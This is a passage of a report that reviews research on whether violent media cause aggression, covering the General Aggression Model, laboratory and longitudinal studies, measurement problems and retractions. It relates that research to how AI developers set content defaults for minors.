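# Violent and sexual media research and the setting of AI content defaults for minors

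## The dispute over media harm and the choice AI developers face

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have studied whether watching, reading or playing out violence makes people, especially the young, more likely to hurt others. They have also studied how sexual media affect young people, and they still disagree on both questions. Companies that build AI chatbots now face a version of the same problem, because a chatbot can write violent or sexual material on request and act it out with the user.

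A 14-year-old might ask a chatbot to write a bloody battle scene for a fantasy story. The chatbot could write the scene as asked, write a tamer one, or decline. The teenager might then suggest acting out the fight through roleplay, a form of interactive fiction in which the chatbot speaks as a character and the user takes part. Each would play one fighter, and they would take turns describing the fight in text. Nothing in the conversation suggests that the teenager means anyone harm. Many novels for teenagers contain scenes like the first one, and the second request most resembles video games and tabletop roleplaying.

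### What a content default is

A content default is what an AI system will produce or refuse when nobody has changed a setting. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a *Model Spec* describing how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version prohibited extreme gore, except in artistic and similar contexts. The rule could allow or prohibit a battle scene, depending on how much blood counts as extreme.

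OpenAI uses the word "default" more narrowly than this report does. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the company's best guess at what people want when they have not said, and separates them from hard rules that no user or outside developer can switch off. The two feel the same to a 14-year-old typing a first message, and this report uses "default" for both.

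A developer can set a default at several points, the earliest of which is training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its safeguards staff work with its fine-tuning engineers to decide which behaviours to build into the model. A model trained this way may soften the battle scene without being told to. After training, the developer can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. System prompts are easy to change and can differ between users. OpenAI gives age as an example of a reason to vary its rules in the system prompt. Anthropic tells organisations that serve minors that it may supply a child-safety system prompt for their products, but warns that such measures can fail.

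Classifiers are separate models that check for particular kinds of content during the conversation. When one detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether. In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made classifier policies for products that teenagers use, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). One policy covers graphic violent content and another covers romantic or violent roleplay, so a developer who adopts them could allow the 14-year-old's written scene and block the acted fight. OpenAI also notes that developers often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filtering too broad.

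In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI announced that users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a version with stronger protections. Parents with linked accounts can manage some of the settings. A 14-year-old who claims to be 30 gets the adult default if the system fails to identify them as a minor.

No developer can avoid having a content default, because the chatbot has to reply somehow. A model with no rule on gore will still write some, in an amount that depends on its training text. Refusing every violent request is also a default, and it deprives young writers of real help.

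OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying solely on the model's own judgement in each case. The assistant has little information beyond the conversation and rarely has a full picture of the user's situation, and intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make when people's values differ. Both reasons apply to the battle scene. The model may have no information that the user is 14, and even if it did, somebody would still have to decide how much blood suits a 14-year-old. Anyone who justifies that decision by pointing to harm needs a view on whether violent media do harm, and researchers are divided on that question.

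### From comic books to Grand Theft Auto

The dispute over media harm is older than computers. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed crime comics for juvenile delinquency, a US Senate subcommittee held hearings, and the publishers adopted a code that banned gore. In 1972 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reported tentative signs that violent television programmes made some children more aggressive.

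Video games faced the same charge almost from the start. In the arcade game *Death Race* (1976), players scored points by running down "gremlins" with a car, and its developers withdrew it after a public outcry, according to the journalist Alex Orlando's *Do Video Games Cause Violence?* Congress held hearings on the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* in 1993 and 1994, and a voluntary ratings system followed. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, much of the public blamed the shooting game *Doom*. *Grand Theft Auto III* (2001), which let players rob and kill people in a city, led to lawsuits accusing its makers of inspiring real murders, according to Scientific American's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, published in September 2026.

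Researchers and professional bodies often made very confident claims in these years. Psychiatric Times' *New evidence suggests media violence effects may be minimal* lists some of them: that only 18 of 3,500 studies had failed to find an effect, that media violence caused 10% to 30% of the violence in society, and that its effect on aggression was comparable to that of smoking on lung cancer. Claims this strong were likely to be challenged, and by the 2010s the field had two recognisable camps.

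Craig Anderson and Douglas Gentile of Iowa State University, Brad Bushman of Ohio State University and their colleagues find real effects of violent media on aggression. *Viewpoints and flashpoints in the study of video game violence and aggression* traces Anderson and Bushman's preference for the laboratory to their background in experimental psychology. In the laboratory, an experimenter can rule out competing explanations by varying the violence in a game while holding other things steady. Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University, Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, the psychologist Malte Elson and their colleagues find trivial effects or none, and attribute many earlier positive results to poor measurement and loose analysis.

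Each side has also questioned the other's motives. Ferguson told Orlando that researchers respond to incentives, and that a finding of no harm is "a hard way to get grant money". *Twenty-Five Years of Research on Violence in Digital Games and Aggression Revisited*, which answers a 2013 review by Elson and Ferguson, argues that scholars who make violent media or use them heavily have their own reasons to deny an effect. It adds that most researchers surveyed believe violent games increase aggression. These arguments do little to settle the dispute, because neither a researcher's bias nor majority opinion determines whether a finding is correct.

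### The terms of the argument

Some of the public confusion comes from the words "aggression" and "violence". Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, define aggression as behaviour that a person directs at someone else with the immediate intent to harm, believing that it will harm and that the other person wants to avoid it. A dentist who causes pain is not being aggressive, because the patient has agreed to the treatment. Violence is aggression that aims at extreme harm, such as death. In their example, a child who pushes another off a tricycle is being aggressive but not violent. Most media studies measure the mild end of this range, and a game could make players ruder for an hour even if games do not cause shootings.

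An effect size measures how strongly two things are related. The usual measure, r, runs from -1 to 1, and researchers conventionally consider 0.10 small. If hours of violent gaming and teachers' ratings of aggression correlate at 0.10 in a school, the hours statistically account for 1% of the variation in those ratings (0.10 squared). A meta-analysis pools many studies of one question. For example, a researcher might combine forty experiments on violent games, give the larger ones more weight, and report a single average r.

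That average can mislead if the published studies are unrepresentative. Suppose ten laboratories run the same experiment, two find an effect by chance, and only those two are published. A reader of the journals would see unanimous support for an effect that does not exist. This is called publication bias. *The Relation of Violent Video Games to Adolescent Aggression* cites a meta-analysis in which the studies no longer supported a harmful effect after correction for this bias. Other meta-analyses still find a harmful effect, and its size remains in dispute.

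Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see any data, guards against a related problem. A team might commit to measuring aggression by how loud a noise players choose to inflict on an opponent. If the team then finds an effect on the length of the noise but not its loudness, it cannot quietly present length as its original measure.

### The General Aggression Model

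The expectation that violent media will do harm rests largely on one theory, the General Aggression Model, which Anderson and Bushman built from several older, narrower ones. It describes what happens in a single social encounter and explains how encounters add up over the years.

In Anderson and Bushman's model, an encounter begins when a person brings traits, beliefs and habits to a situation. The situation may include an insult, a hot room, a visible weapon or the after-effects of a violent film. Exposure to violent media is therefore one input among many, and Anderson and Bushman call provocation by other people perhaps the most important single cause of aggression.

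These inputs change the person's internal state in three ways. First, they affect thoughts. Memory links related ideas, so the idea of a gun brings "shoot" and "hurt" closer to mind, a process psychologists call priming. Second, violent scenes can directly raise hostile feelings. Third, they can raise arousal, or bodily excitement such as a racing heart. Arousal fades slowly, and people sometimes misread what is left of it. A player still keyed up from a game when somebody insults him may mistake the leftover excitement for anger and feel angrier than the insult alone would have made him.

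The next stage is appraisal, in which the person interprets what has just happened. In Anderson and Bushman's example, someone who is bumped in a crowded room is likely to take it as an attack if they have been having aggressive thoughts, but will take it as an accident if they have been thinking about the crowd. This first interpretation is automatic. The person will reconsider it if they have the time and mental capacity and find it both important and unsatisfying. Otherwise, they act on impulse. Reconsidering can calm people down, but it can also bring back old grievances. The person's action, whether aggressive or peaceful, then affects how others respond, and their response influences the next encounter.

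The long-term part of the theory concerns learning by repetition. People store scripts, which are rehearsed sequences of how a kind of situation unfolds and what to do in it. Each rehearsal makes a script easier to retrieve. On this account, a child who has watched several thousand television characters settle a dispute with a gun will have that script ready in many situations where it does not belong. Repeated exposure also dulls the reaction to violence. Over the years the child's outlook becomes more aggressive. As other people respond to this change, relations with teachers and ordinary friends get worse, and the child spends more time with aggressive companions.

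Under the model, the acted fight would be more concerning for the 14-year-old than the written scene, because choosing each blow seems more like rehearsal than reading does. A nightly habit would also be more concerning than one evening. Both conclusions are extrapolations, since Anderson and Bushman drew on studies of television, film and early video games.

### Rival explanations

*Paradigm Change in Aggression Research* (Ferguson and Dyck, 2012) argued that the data had never conclusively supported the General Aggression Model, that newer evidence was turning against it, and that psychologists should retire it. The paper preferred diathesis-stress theories, in which people already disposed to aggression (the diathesis) become aggressive under strain. If that is right, something other than the games must explain why violent gaming and aggression so often go together.

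One possible explanation is selection, meaning that aggressive youths may choose violent games. Surveys would then show a link even if the games did nothing. The 2013 review by Elson and Ferguson relied on this idea, and the reply to it objected that experiments and long-term studies strongly contradict selection. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a study of Chinese junior high school students, found more mixed evidence. Aggression at the first survey did not predict exposure to violent media at the second, which the study counts against selection. But aggression at the second survey did predict exposure at the third, which is the pattern selection would produce.

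Frustration and competition may explain aggression after violent games better than the violence does. Violent games are often fast, difficult and competitive, and a player who has just lost ten rounds may be short-tempered whatever was on the screen. This explanation fits the General Aggression Model, which includes frustration as an input, but it would undermine the claim that violent content causes the aggression. If losing is the cause, a hard football game should produce as much aggression as a bloody shooter, and a chatbot rule about gore would target the wrong cause. To isolate the effect of violent content, an experimenter needs a violent and a non-violent game that match in pace, difficulty and competition.

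A harsh or neglectful home may both make a child aggressive and leave that child alone with games meant for adults. Anderson and Bushman accept part of this. They name poor parenting alongside media violence as a cause of adult aggression, and say that children's aggressive beliefs often come from the family. The camps disagree about how much aggression can still be attributed to the media once a study has taken the home into account.

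These explanations can all be true at once, so a developer need not choose one, but they differ in what a default could achieve. If repetition teaches aggression, limiting long violent roleplay might prevent some of it. If selection or family background accounts for most of the link, the same limit would do little to change how teenagers behave, though it might still keep a young child from being frightened.

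### Where the two camps stand now

Bushman and Ferguson spoke to Scientific American for its September 2026 article, which appeared as players waited for *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Bushman's claim is much more modest than the old comparison with smoking. He says violent media are neither the only risk factor for aggression nor the most important one, and he lists provocation, alcohol, narcissism, poverty and heat among the others. He still holds that people who play violent games grow numb to violent images and come to regard aggression as "no big deal", which makes them more willing to hurt others. Ferguson accepts that games can stir up emotions and leave players stressed, but he thinks the reaction soon passes because the game does not matter to the player the way real events do.

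Ferguson and Bushman both accept that a game can temporarily affect a player's mood, but they disagree about whether such reactions build up into a lasting change, which is the learning step of the General Aggression Model. Ferguson points out that violent crime in the United States fell while gaming spread, and Bushman replies that it would have fallen further without violent games. The national trend is not enough to tell which of them is right, because nobody can observe the same country without violent games.

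Ferguson told Orlando that he advises parents to do what they are comfortable with, while recognising that the choice is "a moral decision, not an empirical one". A parent can decide that way for a child they know well, but a chatbot company decides for millions of children it doesn't know, whose parents would disagree with one another about the battle scene. The company will need to give those parents reasons, and if it cites harm, it will have to say what kind of harm it expects and how much.

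## Laboratory experiments on violent games

A survey can show that aggressive teenagers play more violent games, but only an experiment can show directly that the games made them aggressive. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2015) describe the usual design in *How much evidence is p > .05*. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to play a violent or a non-violent game, then measure hostile feelings, how readily aggressive words come to mind, or aggressive behaviour. Random assignment prevents selection bias because aggressive people are equally likely to land in either group.

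Playing sessions in laboratory experiments are short. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, reviewed the experiments in two large meta-analyses and found a median playing time of 15 minutes and a maximum of two hours. Many of these experiments found an effect. For example, Hollingdale and Greitemeyer (2014), in *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, had 101 people play a violent or a neutral game, then measured their aggression by having them decide how hot to make somebody else's food with chilli sauce. Those who had played the violent game were more aggressive.

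### One experiment from start to finish

In *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (2019), the psychologist Joseph Hilgard and four colleagues modified a single game, *Doom II*, to create closely matched violent and nonviolent versions. In the violent version, the player killed aliens, which burst into fountains of gore. In the other, the player used a device like a remote control to send lost, silly-looking aliens home. The controls and the aliens' movements were the same in both. Each version also had an easy form, in which the aliens walked up and waited, and a hard form, in which they fought back, so the team could test difficulty separately from violence.

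The participants were male students, 19 years old on average, who arrived in pairs and went to separate rooms. Each wrote a short essay on abortion, supposedly for his partner to mark, and then played his version of the game for 15 minutes. An assistant then showed him fake feedback from his partner, with very low marks and the comment "This is the stupidest thing I've ever read." Next, the student felt some painfully cold water and chose how long, from 0 to 80 seconds, his partner would have to hold a fist in it. No one actually had to do this, because the assistant announced that time had run out.

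Players of the gory version chose to leave their partner in the water for about 52 seconds on average, and players of the other version chose about 49. The difference between the averages, divided by the typical spread of the scores, was small (d = 0.11), with a margin of error from -0.13 to 0.35, so it could easily be chance. The game's difficulty made no clear difference either. The more a student disliked the insulting feedback, however, the longer he left his partner in the water (r = 0.33), which suggests that the measure detected something real.

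A result like this does not prove that the effect is zero. Hilgard expected a d of 0.43, based on an influential meta-analysis by Anderson and colleagues, and his data were 14 times more likely if violence had no effect than if it had an effect of that size. But Bushman, Anderson and a colleague later estimated the effect at about 0.30, after allowing for publication bias. The data were only twice as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was that size.

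The team also excluded 171 of the 446 students, including 114 who had guessed what the study was about. Nearly three in ten of the rest chose the maximum of 80 seconds, so no game could have raised their scores further. Firing a device at lost aliens may also be violent enough to raise aggression by itself, though most players did not consider it violent.

### Noise blasts as a measure of aggression

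The most common laboratory measure of adult aggression is the competitive reaction time task, in which the participant believes he is racing an opponent in another room to press a button. The loser of each round hears a blast of noise through headphones, at a volume (and often a length) that the other player has chosen. There is no opponent, and the computer fixes wins and losses in advance, often over 25 rounds. The psychologist Stuart Taylor devised the original version in 1967, using electric shocks. *Regulating Anger under Stress via Cognitive Reappraisal and Sadness* used a recent version with ten levels of noise, the highest about as loud as a smoke alarm, which is uncomfortable but harmless.

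The noise settings measure how willing someone is to give a stranger a mildly unpleasant experience when the rules invite it and nobody will object. This only roughly fits the definition of aggression, because the supposed opponent has agreed to the noise and the player may want to distract a rival rather than hurt him. A player who does want to express annoyance can do so only through the noise. The task also involves no injury, so it cannot measure violence.

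Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, also reanalysed three of their own experiments and found that events in the previous round accounted, on average, for between 13% and 41% of the variation in a player's next noise setting. Much of what the task records is therefore players retaliating for the noise they have just heard. This retaliation is a form of aggression, but it depends on how the experimenter programmed the opponent and has little to do with the video game.

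### One set of noises, three answers

A 25-round session produces up to 50 numbers for each player, which the researcher must reduce to a score. The researcher can average the volumes, multiply volume by length, count only the loudest blasts, or use the first round alone. This freedom is called analytic flexibility. Elson and colleagues counted at least 13 scoring methods in published work. By 2019, a review had found more than 150, according to *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019).

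The invented data below show why the choice matters. Six people each play a violent or a non-violent game, then set the volume for four rounds on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Player | Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violent | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Violent | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| C | Violent | 1 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| D | Non-violent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| E | Non-violent | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
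| F | Non-violent | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The average volume is 5.5 in both groups, so by that measure the violent game had no effect. A researcher who instead counts blasts of 8 or more finds six after the violent game and none after the non-violent one, and concludes that violent games make people more aggressive. A researcher who uses only the first round finds an average volume of 2 after the violent game and 5 after the non-violent one, and concludes that violent games calm people down.

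There is a reasonable argument for each of these scoring choices. Bushman and a colleague once scored only the first round because the opponent had not yet provoked the participant. Anderson and a colleague counted settings of 8 to 10 because those were more clearly aggressive. The choice becomes a problem when a researcher makes it after seeing the data.

In one of the three experiments that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, 84 people played a shooter with either a grenade launcher or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Those with the grenade launcher chose both very loud and very quiet noise blasts more often, so the average was roughly the same in both groups. Of the 13 aggression scores, two showed a statistically significant increase and eleven showed no significant effect. In the largest experiment, with 214 students, none of the 13 scores differed significantly between the violent and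 the non-violent game.

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If a game had no effect and the 13 scores were unrelated to one another, the probability that at least one would be significant by chance would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The scores overlap, so the true probability is lower, but it is still above 5%.

Bushman and his colleague Warburton defend the task in *The competitive reaction time task* (2019). They argue that its flexibility lets researchers test many hypotheses and that there is little evidence of misuse, and they agree that preregistration would increase confidence in the results. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* offers them some support, because the links between noise scores and personality traits changed only slightly with the scoring method. But this doesn't settle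 whether a small difference between two games would remain under a different scoring method. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues have since offered a free standard version of the task, with a single scoring method derived from data, in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*.

### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

The longest experiment described here did not use the noise task. Kühn and colleagues argued that the public wants to know what months of play do, and does not much care how people behave a few minutes after a game. They recruited 90 adults aged 18 to 45 who had played few or no video games in the previous six months, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group played *Grand Theft Auto V*, which rewards violence, another played *The Sims 3*, in which the player looks after a household, and the third played no game. Both gaming groups were to play for at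 least half an hour a day for eight weeks, and they averaged 35 hours on *Grand Theft Auto* and 32 on *The Sims*.

The researchers tested everyone before the eight weeks, just after them, and again two months later. They waited at least a day after the last session before testing again, so that any brief excitement would have passed. The tests measured 52 outcomes covering aggression, sexist attitudes, empathy, impulsiveness, mood and mental control. For each outcome, the researchers compared the *Grand Theft Auto* group with each of the other two groups at both later dates, for a total of 208 statistical tests.

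With 208 tests and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about ten significant results. The team found eight, only three of which pointed towards harm. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 208 = 0.00024). No result remained significant after this correction, or after a more lenient one that limits the share of false alarms among significant results.

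*Grand Theft Auto* is unlikely to have caused one of the uncorrected results, a rise in its players' score on a word-completion test, which measures how readily aggressive words come to mind. Their score rose from 0.11 to 0.19, while that of the *Sims* group rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. But the score of the people who had played nothing rose almost as much as that of the *Grand Theft Auto* group, from 0.12 to 0.19.

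The study's main weakness is its small sample, with groups of 25, 24 and 28 people after dropouts. The team calculated that the study could reliably detect an effect of r = 0.16 in a single test, or 0.22 after the Bonferroni correction. Earlier meta-analyses had reported effects of roughly 0.17 to 0.25, so the study should have detected an effect near the top of that range but could easily have missed one of 0.10. The team also found that the data were, on average, less than three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is weaker support than the "strong evidence" the paper claims.

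Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, also criticised the design of the two-month trial. The two games had little in common, the trial did not control how much participants played, and a player of *Grand Theft Auto V* can spend hours driving without hurting anyone.

The study tested only adults, which is its most serious limit for a company deciding what a 14-year-old may see. The participants had also passed a screening for psychological problems. Kühn and colleagues call for research on children and mention that one meta-analysis found weak evidence that children are more susceptible.

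### Later experiments

Lengersdorff and colleagues tried to correct these faults. They had 89 men with little or no experience of violent games play one of two versions of *Grand Theft Auto V* over two weeks. One group was told to kill as many characters as possible and killed an average of 2,845 each. The other group played with all the violence removed and photographed characters instead. Before and after the two weeks, each man lay in a brain scanner while someone working with the researchers received painful or harmless electric shocks. The men rated how much the shocks hurt that person and also looked at violent pictures.

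The experiment tested Bushman's claim that players grow numb and found evidence against it in these men. The violent game lowered their ratings of the other person's pain by an estimated 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, but the data were about three times more likely if the true effect was zero. For their ratings of how unpleasant it was to watch, the data were nearly eight times more likely if there was no effect. Their reactions to violent pictures had not weakened either. This is stronger evidence for the lack of an effect than the two-month trial supplied, but it concerns empathy in adult men, and the team warns that longer play or more vulnerable people might give a different result.

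*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (2020) reports that, across all types of study, preregistered analyses have been much less likely to support the case against violent games. The *Doom II* experiment is a partial example, because Hilgard registered his hypotheses and design in advance but not his analysis plan. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019) offers the opposing explanation that a modest effect will fail to appear in some studies. That is true of any single experiment, but it explains less well why null results are more common among preregistered analyses.

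A different explanation is that participants work out what the researchers want to show. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) ran a preregistered study in which 788 adults took a version of the noise task. They told half of them that the study aimed to confirm that players of violent games are more aggressive, and the other half that it aimed to confirm that they are not. In the second group, people who often played action and adventure games gave longer blasts (r = 0.18). In the first group, the link disappeared because regular players had toned down their blasts. A follow-up with 1,182 people used a questionnaire and included a group that was told nothing about the aim. There too, regular players appeared less aggressive only when they thought the researchers wanted to show that they were aggressive.

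Some null results may understate the link between games and aggression. The study measured what people already played rather than assigning them games, so it cannot show that the games caused the longer blasts. It does show that participants can adjust their noise settings to make a point, which makes results from the task harder to interpret.

Experiments on minors remain rare and mild. In *Violent or competitive*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 90 adolescents 20-minute sessions of violent and competitive material as text, video or a game. They then asked the adolescents how spicy, from 1 to 7, they would make a stranger's meal. The average answer was 3.8 after violent material and 2.9 after competitive material. The gap was widest for video (4.9 against 3.5), followed by text (3.5 against 2.4) and games (3.1 against 2.6).

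The text result is the most relevant to chatbots in these experiments, but it is weak evidence. The violent text described a father beating his daughter until she became depressed, which has little in common with a fantasy battle. The violent game was the cartoonish *Plants vs. Zombies*. The hot sauce was hypothetical, so the adolescents knew they were not hurting anyone. The experiment had no neutral material for comparison, and the paper is inconsistent about whether each adolescent was given one medium or all three.

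### Retractions

Journals have withdrawn several studies that linked violent media to harm. The best known is Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman's "Boom, Headshot!" paper, a study of 151 college students. Ohio State University's *Video Games Can Teach How to Shoot Guns More Accurately* presented it as the first study to show that ordinary players of shooting games with realistic human targets could become better shots with a gun. In 2015, outside researchers reported irregularities in the data to the university. The original data were missing, according to Retraction Watch's *Group whose findings support video game-violence link loses another paper*, and the journal's editors, Gibbs and Knobloch-Westerwick (2017), retracted the paper. The university found Whitaker guilty of misconduct and revoked her PhD, but found no evidence tying Bushman to wrongdoing, according to Retraction Watch's *After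 losing two video game-violence papers, co-author's weapons paper is flagged* (2017).

Bushman had a second paper, on violent cartoons, retracted after Hilgard noticed that its effect was implausibly large. A third retraction and a major correction to another paper followed in 2018, as Retraction Watch reported in *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018).

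The retractions most relevant to minors involve Qian Zhang of Southwest University in China. Two of his retracted papers concerned adolescents, one of them on aggression after violent games, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts two papers linking exposure to violence to aggressive behavior* (2019). The University of Michigan's *Research linking violent entertainment to aggression retracted* reports that Hilgard had found impossible statistics and nearly identical results in three papers, and that Zhang at first refused to show him the data. Retraction Watch's *Which takes longer to produce* (2022) counts four of Zhang's papers retracted by February 2022.

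These cases barely change the evidence on whether violent games cause aggression, because the shooting study measured marksmanship and dozens of other experiments remain in print. They also don't show that one camp is more careless than the other, because a sceptic who looks for suspiciously large effects will mostly find errors in papers that report them. They do matter for the evidence on adolescents, since there were few experiments on that group to begin with.

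### Whether laboratory aggression predicts the real thing

Anderson, Bushman and their allies answer much of this criticism by arguing that people who are aggressive on laboratory measures are also aggressive outside the laboratory. Researchers not involved in the dispute over games often accept this. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* (2026), a study of antisocial behaviour that used the noise task, cites Warburton and Bushman on the task's agreement with real-world aggression. The link between annoyance and cold water in the *Doom II* experiment also suggests that laboratory measures respond to provocation, as a measure of aggression should.

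If people who start fights do choose louder blasts, the task would be a fair way of telling aggressive people from gentle ones. That would not show that a game which raises someone's settings for ten minutes has made that person more likely to start a fight. Similarly, a high resting heart rate can be a sign of poor fitness, and coffee can raise the heart rate, but coffee does not make people unfit. Researchers would also have to show that the players whose settings rose after a violent game went on to hurt more people than they otherwise would have, which none of the experiments described above did.

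The laboratory effect may also fade within about 15 minutes, according to work cited by Kühn and colleagues. A single short session cannot test the General Aggression Model's prediction that such effects add up over years.

### Why children are missing from the long experiments

The most informative experiment would randomly assign several thousand children to play very violent games for years or to avoid them, and then compare how often they fought. No ethics committee is likely to approve it, because children cannot give full consent and, if the General Aggression Model is right, the study would make some of them more aggressive, perhaps permanently. Researchers who expect harm would find the experiment hardest to justify. Those who expect none would still have to persuade parents to let a 9-year-old play a game made for adults, with no benefit to the child.

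Experimenters therefore keep what they give to minors short or tame. Chen and colleagues explained to their adolescents afterwards that the scenarios were fictional, and gave them counselling and a free helpline number. In *Aggressive motivation mediates the influence of prosocial video game play* (2025), young children played either *Lemmings*, a game about rescuing small creatures, or *Tetris* for 15 minutes before the noise task. A 2005 online study that Kühn and colleagues describe comes closest to an exception. Its participants, aged 14 to 68, played a violent game for four weeks, and the researchers found no change in their beliefs about aggression or in how often they behaved aggressively towards others.

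The same objections would apply to an experiment that assigned children to months of gory roleplay with a chatbot. To study the effects of years of exposure, researchers have to follow children who chose their own games and then work out how much of any difference between them is due to the games.

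## Surveys that follow young people over time

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, measured what teenagers play and how they behave more carefully than most surveys do. They questioned 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, and a carer of each, on a single occasion. The teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and estimated how long they spent on each. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study then looked up whether the European ratings board had marked each game as violent. This avoided relying on the teenagers' own judgements of violence, since an aggressive teenager may describe the same game differently from a gentle one.

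The carers rated the teenagers' behaviour on a five-item scale of conduct problems, with statements such as "Often fights with other children or bullies them", and then left the room while the teenagers answered. The study was preregistered, and the journal accepted it in principle before anyone knew the results.

Almost half the girls and about two-thirds of the boys had played a violent game in the past month. Time spent on violent games correlated with the carers' ratings at r = 0.08. After the researchers adjusted for gender and how aggressive the teenagers considered themselves, the figure fell to 0.01. The margin of error ran from -0.08 to 0.10, which excludes the link of about 0.21 that earlier surveys had suggested. Using the games' age ratings or the North American content labels instead made no difference.

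The carers' ratings did correlate at 0.25 with the teenagers' agreement that they spent a lot of time playing video games. Przybylski and Weinstein point out that, without a preregistered plan, someone who wanted a positive result could have based the whole paper on that correlation.

### The 2025 reanalysis

Przybylski and Weinstein published their data, and critics used them to reach the opposite conclusion. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025), in the journal *Aggressive Behavior*, reports that the same teenagers do show a link between violent games and aggression once the measures and statistics are improved. Miles-Novelo's Iowa State University dissertation, *Media effects research* (2022), had already presented a nearly identical two-part analysis. Craig Anderson was one of the dissertation's advisers.

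The reanalysis replaced the division of games into violent and non-violent with a more detailed coding of how much violence each game contains, and it corrected for what the critics call overcontrol. It also criticised the carers' questionnaire as a measure of aggression.

Overcontrol means holding constant something that the supposed cause may have changed. For example, a researcher studying whether a rich diet makes people heavier might compare only people with the same waist measurement. The diet would affect waists as well as weight, so the comparison would hide most of its effect. Similarly, if violent games make teenagers more aggressive, both their own and their carers' ratings of their aggression should rise. The two ratings were closely related in this survey (r = 0.62 for physical aggression), so adjusting for one removes much of the variation in the other.

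There is also a good reason to make the adjustment, because it guards against selection. The right analysis depends on whether the aggression came before or after the games, which a survey that questions everyone only once cannot show.

Overcontrol cannot fully explain the null result, because the link was only 0.08 before any adjustment. A larger link would have to come from the critics' new measures. The critics designed these after the original data and result were public, so they had more freedom than Przybylski and Weinstein had allowed themselves.

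### Comparing people with each other and with themselves

Researchers who question the same teenagers repeatedly can test whether those who generally spend more time playing violent games are also generally more aggressive than other teenagers, which is a between-person comparison. They can also make a within-person comparison, which tests whether a teenager becomes more aggressive after playing these games more than he usually does.

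The invented figures below describe two boys who answer a survey every six months. Each boy reports how many hours a week he plays violent games and how many fights he has had since the last survey. The table gives two versions of Adam's fight counts.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's hours | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's fights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
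| Adam's hours | 10 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Adam's fights, if games have no effect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adam's fights, if games raise aggression | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Adam plays and fights more than Ben by the same amounts in both versions, so the within-person comparison can distinguish the versions but the between-person comparison cannot. At wave 2, Adam plays four hours more than usual. If games have no effect, he reports his usual four fights at wave 3, but if they raise aggression, he reports six. At wave 3 he plays four hours less than usual, and in the version where games raise aggression, his fights then drop to two.

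A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model does this for thousands of people at once. It first splits every score into three parts:

score = the average for everyone at that wave + the person's stable difference from the average + the person's deviation at that wave

The stable difference is the "random intercept". The model then uses the deviations at one wave to predict those at the next:

next aggression deviation = a × current aggression deviation + b × current gaming deviation + an unexplained remainder

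The number b is the within-person effect of gaming on aggression. It is zero in the first version of Adam's story and half a fight per extra hour in the second. A matching equation tests for selection by predicting gaming from earlier aggression. The between-person link is the correlation between people's stable differences in gaming and those in aggression.

A harsh home or a bad temper that stays the same throughout the study is part of the stable difference, so it cannot be mistaken for an effect of games. Changes during the study can still mislead researchers. If Adam's parents separate, that alone may make him play and fight more.

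The within-person effect is the more useful of the two for setting a content default, because a default can change only what a teenager is exposed to.

### Three thousand Czech adolescents

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, applied this model to 3,010 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16 at the start. The adolescents completed four surveys, six months apart, between June 2021 and December 2022. Each time, they named up to three games they played most and rated their own physical and verbal aggression, how well they understood other people's feelings (cognitive empathy) and how strongly they shared those feelings (affective empathy).

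The team used 0-to-5 violence ratings from Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for parents, and trained two raters to score the games it had not covered. Each adolescent's exposure score was the rating of the most violent game they had named.

Adolescents who generally played more violent games were also more physically aggressive (r = 0.24) and slightly more verbally aggressive (r = 0.12). But when someone's games became more violent than usual, their aggression and empathy did not change significantly six months later. The study tested for such a change twelve times, covering four outcomes over three intervals between surveys. The standardised effects on physical aggression differed in direction (-0.02, -0.08 and 0.06).

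This does not rule out a modest effect, because the margin of error around the last estimate reached 0.16. The team treated 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large for this type of result.

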